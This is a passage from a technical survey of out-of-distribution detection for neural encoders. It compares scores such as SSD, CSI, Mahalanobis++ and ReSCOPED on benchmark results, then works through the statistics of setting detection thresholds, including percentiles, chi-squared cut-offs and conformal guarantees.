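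The same paper's two tables of ImageNet results contradict each other. For photographs of textures, the main table lists an AUROC of 95.4% for SSD and 85.1% for a network trained with labels, while the appendix lists 85.4% for SSD and 95.4% for the supervised network. The figures for house numbers and synthetic blobs are reversed in the same way, so one table apparently has two columns swapped. This makes the result for ImageNet-O, a set of images that closely resemble ImageNet's classes, uncertain. The main table lists 45.2% for SSD and 75.5% for the supervised network, and the appendix leaves out ImageNet-O. If the mistake is in the main table and affects all its ImageNet rows, SSD scored 75.5% and the supervised network 45.2%.

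### Scores from other training tasks

A network can also learn from unlabelled images by predicting how a program has rotated them. The program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle. For a picture of a dog, it helps to know which way up dogs usually are, and the network may lack this knowledge for objects that were not in its training data. If $p_r(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct angle when $x$ is turned by $r$ degrees, a simple outlier score is the average loss over the four angles:

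$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} \log p_r(x)$$

The score is 0.01 if the network gives each correct angle a probability of 99%, and 1.39 if it gives all four angles equal probability. But an unfamiliar object may score low because something else in the picture, such as the sky, shows which way is up, and a familiar object such as a ball may score high because it looks the same at every angle. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced contrastive training with rotation prediction, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 97.9% when the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers and 81.2% when they were CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

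*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) combined rotation with contrastive training. It counts only mildly altered copies of an image as partners. It treats strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, as different images and trains the encoder to move them away from the original. It also trains the network to recognise which strong alteration was applied. The rotated copies stand in for the OOD inputs that the training data lack. The method is less suitable for images with no natural upright position, such as cells under a microscope, because their rotated copies are also normal images.

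The central part of CSI's score combines the direction of the feature vector $z$ with its length:

$$S_{\text{con}}(x) = -\lVert z \rVert \, \max_m \cos(z, z_m)$$

Here $z_m$ runs over the features of the training images, so an input counts as familiar if its vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as some training vector. The full score sums this quantity over the rotated copies of $x$ and also includes how well the network recognises each rotation. The length is useful because contrastive training tends to lengthen the vectors of in-distribution inputs, as Salehi and colleagues note. SSD discards the length when it normalises its features. Discarding it may matter little for other encoders, since Müller and Hein found that OOD inputs do not generally have shorter vectors.

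CSI and SSD performed almost equally well when trained on CIFAR-10. CSI's AUROC was 99.8% on house numbers and 89.2% on CIFAR-100. CSI did better when the training data came from a single CIFAR-10 class and the other nine classes served as outliers. It averaged 94.3% and SSD 90.0%, even though Sehwag and colleagues had adapted SSD to this task with a lower temperature and a penalty that pulled the features towards their mean. This fits Yousef's argument against spreading features evenly when there is only one class.

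### Other distances between features

Rotation prediction and CSI need neither class labels nor examples of outliers. Some of the other scores need one or the other.

| Score | What it measures | Class labels | Known outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the $k$-th closest training example | No | No |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance to the closest class, minus distance to the data as a whole | Yes | No |
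| Mahalanobis++ | Distance to the closest class, after normalising the features | Yes | No |
| Few-shot SSD | Distance to the training data, minus distance to known outliers | No | Yes |
| SSD+ | SSD's distance, with an encoder trained on labels | Yes | No |

The nearest-neighbour score comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022). It normalises all feature vectors to length 1, sorts the training vectors by their distance from the new vector $z$, and returns the $k$-th smallest distance:

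$$r_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Using a $k$ above 1 prevents a single odd training image from making a similar input look familiar. The score requires no assumption about the shape of the data. In the earlier example with two groups centred on −5 and 5, one overall mean made an input at 0 look perfectly normal, whereas the nearest-neighbour score would mark it as unusual because few training points are nearby. The detector has to store and search the features of every training image, but approximate search methods can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds. A more serious drawback is that the score uses Euclidean distance, which gives the most weight to the directions that were least useful in SSD's features.

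Relative Mahalanobis distance, proposed in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, uses two distances. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of class $c$, $\Sigma$ the covariance within classes, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ the mean and covariance of all the training data. The score is

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

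The subtraction is meant to help with near OOD inputs, which differ from the training data in only a few respects. In a plain Mahalanobis distance, random variation in hundreds of other directions can hide such a difference. Variation unrelated to the classes adds the same amount to both distances, so subtracting one from the other removes it. With ten classes, the relative score depends on at most nine combinations of the features. The paper reports gains on image, language and biology benchmarks. The largest gains, up to 15% in AUROC, were on genomic data.

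The cancellation also removes evidence, possibly much of what reveals a far OOD input. The relative score keeps only nine combinations, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that house numbers stood out from CIFAR-10 just as clearly without the nine directions of highest variance. The relative score also can't work with SSD's single cluster, because with only one class the two distances are identical and every input scores zero. A label-free version would have to divide the data into several clusters first.

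Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's version with normalised features, needs labels only to compute the class means. Their comparison of 44 ImageNet classifiers also ranks the distances. The figures are FPR95 percentages averaged over five OOD sets; lower is better.

| Score | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 |
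| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 |

Nearest neighbour is the only score in this table that uses neither labels nor a classifier's output, and it still beat confidence. Normalisation made the largest difference for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels, a model closely related to SSD's encoder, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. It also helped one vision transformer on 17 sets of simple synthetic images. The plain Mahalanobis score missed at least 10% of the images in 14 sets, while Mahalanobis++ missed fewer than 10% in all of them.

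Unusual training images can also inflate the variance along some directions, so that OOD inputs that deviate in those directions score too low. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* by adjusting the covariance for each new input. They reduce it along the input's own direction, but only within the low-variance part of the feature space, to preserve the training data's main structure. Their score also uses class means.

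### Known outliers and labels

Sometimes a few examples of the expected outliers are available. The few-shot version of SSD then compares two distances:

$$S_k(x) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \;-\; (z-\mu_U)^\top \Sigma_U^{-1}(z-\mu_U)$$

The mean $\mu_U$ and covariance $\Sigma_U$ describe the known outliers. An input scores high if it is far from the training data and close to those outliers. Because there are far fewer outliers than features, Sehwag and colleagues made ten altered copies of each one and estimated $\Sigma_U$ with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

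With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the AUROC rose from 69.6% to 74.8% with one example per OOD class and to 78.3% with five. Shrinkage accounted for most of the gain, since the AUROC reached 77.1% without the altered copies. With 1,000 outlier images, the AUROC was 89.4%. "Few-shot" slightly understates the number of images used, because five per class means 50 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. The examples don't always help. For an encoder trained on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, five examples per class lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.8% to 90.0%.

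A greater risk is that the real outliers will differ from the known ones. Suppose the training data have a mean of 0, the known outliers have a mean of 10, and both have a variance of 1. The score simplifies to $20x - 100$. A new input at 10 scores 100, and a typical training input at 0 scores −100, as intended. But an input at −10 scores −300, which ranks it as more familiar than a typical training input, although it is as far from the training mean as the known outliers are. The tests all used outliers from the same source as the known ones, so they could not reveal this problem.

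SSD+ uses labels during training, with a contrastive loss that treats all images of the same class as matches. It then scores inputs with SSD's usual distance from one overall mean. The AUROC rose from 90.6% to 93.4% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only from 69.6% to about 71% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the hardest pair. The paper's main comparison lists SSD+ at 78.3% on the hardest pair, but that figure comes from the confidence of a classifier trained on the features, and an ordinary classifier's confidence reached 78.0%.

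### Frozen encoders

All versions of SSD train a new encoder for each data set. An alternative is to use a frozen encoder, already trained on a much larger collection, and fit only the score to the in-distribution data. This avoids training a new encoder and gives the detector features that an encoder could not have learned from a small data set. Many recent studies use DINO, a series of self-supervised image encoders from Meta.

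*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several frozen encoders, using ImageNet as the in-distribution data. DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score did best, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% on four common test sets. The best earlier method built on an encoder that matches images with captions reached 23.0%, but it used text prompts adapted to ImageNet. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four sets, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy some of the features that make a frozen encoder useful.

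They also report an FPR95 of 8.9% for frozen DINOv2 on two harder sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO. This is difficult to reconcile with the 54.7% that Janiak and colleagues measured on NINCO with the same base-size encoder and the same kind of score. If their figure is right, the average over the two sets must be at least 27%, even if the detector caught every ImageNet-O image. The set-ups may differ in details such as the choice of $k$, but the 8.9% needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

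### A simple and a complex score on the same features

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked whether a more elaborate score is worth using when the encoder is good. They tested 59 combinations of encoder and task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They kept every encoder frozen and used no labels.

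Their simple score is the Mahalanobis distance from one overall mean, as in SSD, with a constant of 0.0001 added to every eigenvalue of the covariance. It is a global score, because a single mean and covariance describe all the data. The elaborate one, ReSCOPED, is local. It uses a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from the training features. From this task the network learns the gradient $g(z)$ of the log density, which gives the direction in which the features become more probable and how fast. ReSCOPED then computes

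$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

where $\kappa(z)$ measures how sharply the log density curves downwards around $z$. For a Gaussian with $d$ features, a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, $g(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = d$, so $T(z)$ is the squared length of $z$ divided by $d$. Typical samples have a squared length close to $d$, which makes $T$ about 1. At the centre $T$ is 0, although the density is highest there, because in a high-dimensional Gaussian almost no samples lie near the centre.

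The outlier score depends on how rare a value of $T$ is in the training data, so both unusually high and unusually low values count as suspicious. This avoids the error of early generative detectors, which accepted images of house numbers because their models assigned them high density. Training the diffusion model took two minutes on one graphics processor, and scoring an input added about 5.4 milliseconds for a language model with 2,560 features.

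The table shows AUROCs in per cent for three sizes of DINOv3, with the Mahalanobis score first and ReSCOPED second. The last column is an average over two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and uses a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the in-distribution data.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 / near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.7 and 99.4 | 86.4 and 86.4 | 70.7 and 61.4 |
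| Base | 99.0 and 96.8 | 92.3 and 91.9 | 79.7 and 83.4 |
| Large | 98.3 and 96.9 | 97.0 and 96.9 | 88.7 and 88.2 |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the scores shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5, and ReSCOPED went from trailing with the small encoder to leading with the base one. Both scores improved greatly on near OOD inputs as the encoder grew. ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the large encoder when CIFAR-100 was the training data and CIFAR-10 the OOD set, the pair on which SSD reached 69.6%. According to Barkley and colleagues, this nearly matches the results of earlier encoders fine-tuned with labels.

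Larger encoders were slightly worse at detecting house numbers, though, and older ones were much worse. With base-size encoders, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on house numbers was 76.1% for DINOv1, 82.9% for DINOv2 and 99.0% for DINOv3. SSD had achieved 99.6% in 2021 with an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two scores widened from 7.8 points for DINOv1 to 13.1 for DINOv2, then narrowed to 2.2 for DINOv3. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score was better with DINOv2 (95.2%) than with DINOv3 (92.3%).

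The averages that Barkley and colleagues plot obscure some of this variation. They cover nine pairs of small-image data sets, and in the six pairs with house numbers or faces as training data, both scores reached at least 99.3% with every DINO encoder. Averages over such easy tasks will show a small gap between any two scores, so the ImageNet-200 results are better evidence that the scores converge.

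The language results point the same way, with one exception. The tasks were to recognise requests that a virtual assistant does not handle (CLINC150) and to tell film reviews from other text (SST). The features for each text were averages over all its tokens. The table again lists the Mahalanobis score first.

| Language model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 and 81.5 | 96.5 and 80.2 |
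| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6 and 85.6 | 93.9 and 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 and 86.1 | 93.4 and 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 and 90.0 | 95.1 and 94.9 |

On SST, the gap between scores fell from 17.5 points to 0.2 as Qwen3 model size increased, so the choice of score mattered less for larger models. The best SST result still came from BERT, a much older and smaller model, with the Mahalanobis score. On CLINC150, there was hardly any gap to begin with.

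The Mahalanobis score is simpler than ReSCOPED and was at least as good with the largest encoder of each family, so it is a sensible default for a strong frozen encoder. Barkley and colleagues point out that they compared only two kinds of score and that the pattern might not hold on harder tasks.

Medical images seem to be such a task. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) tested frozen encoders on chest X-rays and skin lesions. Mahalanobis++ generally got worse when they replaced a small encoder with a base-size one, both with DINOv3 and with an encoder trained on labels. They suspect that the covariance becomes harder to estimate as the number of features grows from 384 to 768. The formula from the previous section supports this for the skin lesions, which had only 1,535 training images. If the features were Gaussian and the covariance had no correction, new in-distribution inputs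 would score 1.3 times as high as the training data with 384 features, and twice as high with 768.

MaRS, the score introduced in the study, trains an autoencoder on the frozen features and applies the Mahalanobis distance to its reconstruction errors. It was less sensitive to encoder size and, without labels, averaged an AUROC of 86.0% over five medical tests, compared with 85.3% for Mahalanobis++ and 83.8% for nearest neighbour. These differences are small compared with the differences between tasks. All three scores were almost perfect on cell images from unrelated medical applications, but none of the nine detectors in the study exceeded 59.2% at telling one broad group of skin lesions from another.

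### Why encoders differ

Janiak and colleagues tested over 20 frozen encoders with all of ImageNet as the in-distribution data and measured the average FPR95 over five OOD sets. Both scores in this table use the ImageNet labels, even when the encoder was trained without them.

| Encoder | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | ImageNet | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| ViT, base | ImageNet-21k | 53.2 | 39.8 |
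| ViT, base | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| ViT, large | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| EVA02, base | ImageNet-21k | 56.5 | 36.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 142 million images, no labels | 33.8 | 41.4 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with thousands of classes beyond the usual 1,000. The first three encoders have the same architecture, so the range from 35.7% to 53.2% is due to training alone. The relative score greatly improved results for encoders trained on ImageNet-21k without further training on ImageNet, but it worsened DINOv2's results. The OOD set matters at least as much as the encoder. With the plain Mahalanobis score, DINOv2 missed 1.4% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and 77.3% of those from SSB-hard.

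The two properties that guided the choice of $\beta$ in the previous section also go a long way towards predicting these differences. One is the number of directions in which the data vary locally, called the local intrinsic dimensionality. If the data locally fill $m$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$, so doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^m$. Janiak and colleagues estimate $m$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the nearest $k = 50$ examples:

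$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

They average this over the data set. To measure the other property, how quickly variance falls within classes, they sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, fit a straight line to their logarithms, and take its steepness $|s|$. Across encoders, a lower product $m|s|$ went with fewer missed OOD inputs. They interpret this as a trade-off in which features that vary in few directions locally need more compact classes for reliable detection.

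The product is useful for comparing encoders because it requires no OOD examples, but the evidence for it is correlational, and its meaning is not settled. When the same researchers adjusted the length of the feature vectors within a single encoder, their selection rule usually chose a setting where the product was high, not low. They acknowledge that the pattern across encoders need not hold within one. Computing the steepness also requires class labels. For a label-free Mahalanobis score with one overall mean, they found the strongest correlations with two other properties, the covariance of the whole data set and the spread of the class means, but computing the second also requires labels.

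### Have the encoders already seen the test images?

CIFAR-10 contains no images of house numbers, so an SSD encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 has not been trained on them, but a frozen encoder may have been. Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million images and DINOv3 on nearly 1.7 billion, and datasets this large may well contain the test images, or at least many pictures of the same kinds of object. Neither Barkley and colleagues nor Janiak and colleagues checked for this overlap.

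Even with an overlap, the test images would still be OOD, because they would differ from the data used to fit the score. A CIFAR-100 picture, for example, is OOD for a detector fitted to CIFAR-10. But the test would show that the encoder can separate two familiar kinds of image, and not necessarily that it gives a truly new kind a distinctive feature vector. The results could then be too optimistic for inputs that are also new to the encoder. The rise from SSD's 69.6% to 94.3% with DINOv3 may likewise partly reflect what the newer encoder had already learned about both data sets, rather than progress in detection alone.

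One clear case of overlap is SSB-hard, which takes its classes from ImageNet-21k. An encoder trained on ImageNet-21k with labels has already learned the classes it is supposed to treat as unfamiliar. The overlap gave the base-size ViT little visible advantage. Adding ImageNet-21k to its training reduced its Mahalanobis miss rate on SSB-hard from 84.3% to 75.9%, but reduced it more on NINCO, from 55.7% to 40.5%. Overlap may still have had an effect, because training on more images also improves features in general.

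The poor results on skin lesions may mean that frozen encoders do worse on subjects that are rare in their training data. But that test also had few in-distribution images and two very similar groups, either of which could explain the result. A better experiment would be to train two encoders on the same collection, one with all images of the test classes removed, and compare their miss rates.

Some published results look worse than they should because, as Müller and Hein point out, most of the OOD sets in the standard ImageNet benchmark contain images of ImageNet classes. If 10% of an OOD set were really in-distribution, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 9.5%, because it should accept 95% of those images, and its AUROC could not exceed 95%. NINCO has no such images, and Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain score by 10.9 points there, compared with an average of 7.6 points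 over all five sets.

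## Setting the threshold from in-distribution data

The FPR95 figures in the previous section assume a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. In a benchmark, researchers can set that threshold from the test inputs, but a deployed detector needs one before its inputs arrive. Practitioners usually choose it from in-distribution data alone, because they rarely have examples of the outliers the detector will encounter.

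Known outliers can also be a poor guide to new ones. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) note that new attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, so a detector fitted to known unsafe requests to language models may generalise poorly to others. Known examples can still improve detection, however. For one model, a classifier trained on labelled unsafe requests had an AUROC of 97.2%, compared with 91.3% for a Mahalanobis score fitted only to safe ones. The unsafe requests fell mostly into a few of the clusters that the safe requests formed, so the researchers corrected the scores cluster by cluster. When they used 1% of OOD data for this correction, their best methods came close to optimal.

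In-distribution data is enough to set the false-flag rate but not the miss rate. The scores of 1,000 in-distribution inputs show roughly what share of such inputs any threshold would flag, but Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) explain in *The Signal in the Noise* that controlling misses requires an assumption about how out-of-distribution inputs differ from in-distribution ones. With SSD trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the same threshold missed 2% of the house-number images but half of the CIFAR-100 images.

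Bomatter and colleagues then analyse one possible assumption, that the outliers have the same Gaussian shape as the in-distribution data but a different spread. Suppose a Mahalanobis score uses 2,048 Gaussian features and its threshold flags 5% of benign inputs. If the outliers' variance is 10% larger in every direction, the detector misses about 8% of them. If it is 2% larger, the detector misses about 84%. If it is smaller than in the in-distribution data, the detector misses more than 95%. The calibration data do not show which case applies.

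### The highest benign score, or a percentile

The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score among the benign calibration inputs and accepts anything that scores no higher. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, considered this rule for a system that defends image classifiers against adversarial examples. The system uses SSD to send suspicious images to models trained to withstand attacks and the rest to ordinary models, which are more accurate on benign images. But a few benign images scored at least as high as most of the adversarial ones, so with the maximum as the threshold, the system would have treated most attacks as benign.

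One odd image can cause this problem. If 999 calibration scores lie between 1,900 and 2,300 and a badly cropped photograph scores 3,500, the threshold is 3,500. Under this rule, the size of the calibration set also determines the average false-flag rate. A new benign input scores highest among $n+1$ benign inputs with probability $1/(n+1)$, so this rate is 1% with 99 calibration inputs and 0.01% with 9,999. Collecting more calibration data therefore raises the threshold and the number of misses.

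A percentile avoids both problems. Amich and colleagues set the threshold at the $k$-th percentile of the benign scores and recommend a $k$ between 85 and 95. One extreme score among 1,000 can move the 95th percentile by at most one position in the ranking. Undetected outliers in the calibration set can still raise the threshold. If 20 of the 1,000 calibration inputs are outliers with very high scores, only about 30 of the 980 benign inputs score above the 95th percentile. The false-flag rate is then about 3% instead of 5%, and the detector misses more outliers than the user intended.

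The $k$th percentile is computed from benign scores, but the choice of $k$ can also depend on outliers. Amich and colleagues plotted the scores of benign CIFAR-10 images beside those of images altered by one attack, and found that the 85th to 95th percentiles of the benign scores lay above the average benign score and below the average adversarial one. They allow $k$ to vary with the data and the attack, so choosing it uses some knowledge of the outliers. The next section covers the practical drawbacks of the 90th and 95th percentiles.

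SSD's published algorithm also uses a percentile. The user specifies the share $T$ of in-distribution inputs that the detector must accept, which Sehwag and colleagues call the required true-positive rate. The algorithm sets aside part of the in-distribution data as a calibration set and uses the rest to train the encoder and compute the mean and covariance. It then scores the calibration set and picks the threshold that accepts a share $T$ of it. A $T$ of 95% means a target false-flag rate of 5%.

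### A cut-off from the chi-squared distribution

If the features are Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, the threshold can be calculated without calibration data. The Mahalanobis score is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean along each principal direction, measured in standard deviations. These deviations are $d$ independent standard normal variables, so the score follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. The threshold for a false-flag rate $\alpha$ is the value that the score exceeds with probability $\alpha$ under this distribution.

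With two features, the chance of a score above $s$ is $e^{-s/2}$, which gives a threshold of 5.99 for a false-flag rate of 5%. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the point (2, 0) scored 1 and would pass. The point (0, 0.8) scored 16 and would be flagged, since only about one in 3,000 benign inputs scores at least that high. A user who wants one false flag per million inputs can also calculate the threshold directly from the formula, whereas a percentile would require more than a million calibration inputs.

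In high dimensions, small departures from the Gaussian shape can greatly change how many benign inputs the rule flags. With 2,048 features, the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 2,048 and a standard deviation of 64, so the 5% threshold is 2,154, just 5% above the mean. Suppose that all of an input's deviations from the mean share a scale factor, and that this factor varies from input to input with a standard deviation of 5%. If the average squared factor is 1, the covariance doesn't change, but the standard deviation of the scores more than triples, and the detector flags about 30% of benign inputs instead of 5%.

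Real features vary in ways like this. Müller and Hein, for example, measured uneven vector lengths. Normalising the vectors removes that variation, but vectors of length 1 can't be exactly Gaussian either. If they were spread evenly over the sphere, the chi-squared threshold would never flag anything. The theory of Betser and colleagues gives the rule only limited support because it covers a fixed number of directions, while the score adds up all of them.

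### The conformal rule

A small change to the percentile rule gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores. Let $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ be the scores of $n$ calibration inputs in increasing order, and let $\alpha$ be the false-flag rate that the user will tolerate. The conformal rule sets

$$\lambda = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing.

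With $\alpha$ = 5% and 999 calibration inputs, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. With 99 inputs it is the 95th smallest, and with 19 it is the highest. With 18, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate of at most 5%. The rule needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration inputs, or 99 for a rate of 1%.

A new benign input scores above $\lambda$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The proof of this bound uses only the ranking of the scores.

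1. Take the $n$ calibration scores together with the score of one new benign input, and suppose that no two are equal.
2. If all orderings of these $n+1$ scores are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.
3. The new score exceeds $s_{(k)}$ exactly when at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is at least $k+1$.
4. There are $n+1-k$ such ranks, so the probability of a flag is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$.
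5. Since $k \ge (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, this probability is at most $\alpha$.

With 999 inputs, the new score must rank in the top 50 of 1,000 to be flagged, which has a probability of exactly 5%. Rounding can lower this probability, but by less than $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower it further, because the detector flags only inputs that score strictly above the threshold.

The only assumption is in step 2. It is exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores doesn't change how probable they are. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The usual way to ensure it is to finish building the score before looking at the calibration inputs, and to draw those inputs from the same source as later benign inputs. If that source changes, the guarantee no longer holds, a case covered in a later section.

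Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Much of the literature concerns sets of possible answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Thresholding an outlier score is a simpler use of the same idea. The technique makes no assumptions about the model, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses, so the encoder may be badly trained and the features far from Gaussian. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) applies the rule in a setting close to SSD's, with features from contrastive training, no labels and $\alpha$ fixed at 5%.

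Because the guarantee holds for any score, it does not show that a detector is good. A random score also satisfies it and would miss 95% of outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the rule as a hypothesis test in which controlling false alarms often leads to low power, meaning a low chance of catching real outliers.

The guarantee also applies only to the average false-flag rate over all benign inputs. Suppose that 10% of benign photographs are taken at night, and the detector flags 40% of those but only about 1% of the others. The overall false-flag rate is still the guaranteed 5%, but most of the false flags are night photographs. A user can calibrate separately for a few groups known in advance, but *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for every possible input separately without assumptions about the distribution.

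### How far one calibration set can stray

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well. A user has only one set, and its 950th score may happen to be low or high. How far the realised false-flag rate strays follows from another fact about ranks. If $F(s)$ is the share of benign inputs that score at most $s$, and scores vary continuously, then the values $F(s_1), \dots, F(s_n)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The share of benign inputs above the $k$-th smallest score therefore has a known distribution:

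$$1 - F(s_{(k)}) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-k,\ k)$$

The mean of the realised rate is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which agrees with the proof. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the table gives the range that contains the realised rate for 95% of calibration sets. The last column gives a cruder margin, explained below.

| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Realised false-flag rate | DKW margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th score | 1.7% to 10.0% | 13.6 |
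| 999 | 950th score | 3.7% to 6.4% | 4.3 |
| 9,999 | 9,500th score | 4.6% to 5.4% | 1.4 |

About 48% of calibration sets with 999 inputs lead to a false-flag rate above 5%. Someone who needs 95% confidence that their own calibration set will give a rate of at most 5% has to choose a higher threshold. The Beta distribution shows that the 961st score is high enough. This threshold lowers the average false-flag rate to 3.9%, but it also misses some additional outliers.

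The margin in the last column comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits the gap between the true distribution $F$ and the distribution $\hat F$ observed in a sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_s |\hat F(s) - F(s)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $n$ = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.043, so under this bound, a threshold that flags 5% of the calibration set could flag up to about 9.3% of new benign inputs. The Beta calculation gives 6.4%. The DKW bound is looser partly because it uses one margin for the whole distribution, which must be wide enough for the middle, where sampling error is largest. The observed share below the median has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the share below the 95th percentile.

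In exchange, the DKW bound holds for all thresholds simultaneously, so a user can look at the calibration scores and try several thresholds before choosing one. The Beta calculation requires the user to fix the rank $k$ beforehand. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, also derive a bound on the false-flag rate that holds across all thresholds, for any outlier detector.

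Bomatter and colleagues use the DKW inequality for a detector that combines two statistics. They turn each statistic into the share of calibration inputs with a lower or equal value, and take the larger of the two shares as the score. They split the calibration data, using one half to compute the shares and the other to set the threshold for the combined score. Their bound on the false-flag rate for $n$ calibration inputs in total is

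$$\alpha + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)} + \sqrt{\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 5,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, the bound on the false-flag rate is 19.6%, which is too high to be useful. In practice, the detector's false-flag rates on the CIFAR-10 test images were close to their targets. Most of the 14.6 points the bound adds to the target come from errors in the shares. The rank argument avoids this term because, once the first half of the data has fixed the score, the second half and the new inputs are exchangeable, however inaccurate the shares may be.

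### Why calibration inputs must stay out of the fit

A user with little data might fit the detector to all of it and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the same inputs' scores. Those scores are not exchangeable with the scores of new inputs, because the estimated mean and covariance fit the original inputs better. With a large data set, the two groups' average scores differ only slightly, but the threshold can still falsely flag far more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs.

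For Gaussian features, the distributions of both kinds of score are known exactly. With $n$ fitting inputs and $d$ features,

$$s_{\text{fit}} \sim (n-1)\,\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2},\ \tfrac{n-d-1}{2}\right), \qquad s_{\text{new}} \sim \frac{d(n+1)}{n-d}\,F_{d,\,n-d}$$

where $F_{d,n-d}$ is the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent average squares. For 2,048 features and 50,000 fitting inputs, the numbers of an SSD encoder on CIFAR-10, the formulas give these values.

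| | Fitting inputs | New benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2,048 | 2,136 |
| Standard deviation | 63 | 68 |
| 95th percentile | 2,152 | 2,249 |

A threshold of 2,152 is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the average score for new benign inputs, so the detector flags about 40% of them when the user expects 5%. The chi-squared threshold of 2,154 still flags about 39%, even though the features here are perfectly Gaussian, because it assumes the covariance is known and the detector has only an estimate.

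The error grows with the ratio of features to inputs. With 384 features and 50,000 inputs, the false-flag rate would be about 6%. Di Salvo and colleagues also used a 384-feature encoder, but their skin-lesion data had only 1,535 training images. If those features were Gaussian and the covariance were uncorrected, the detector would flag about 99% of new benign images.

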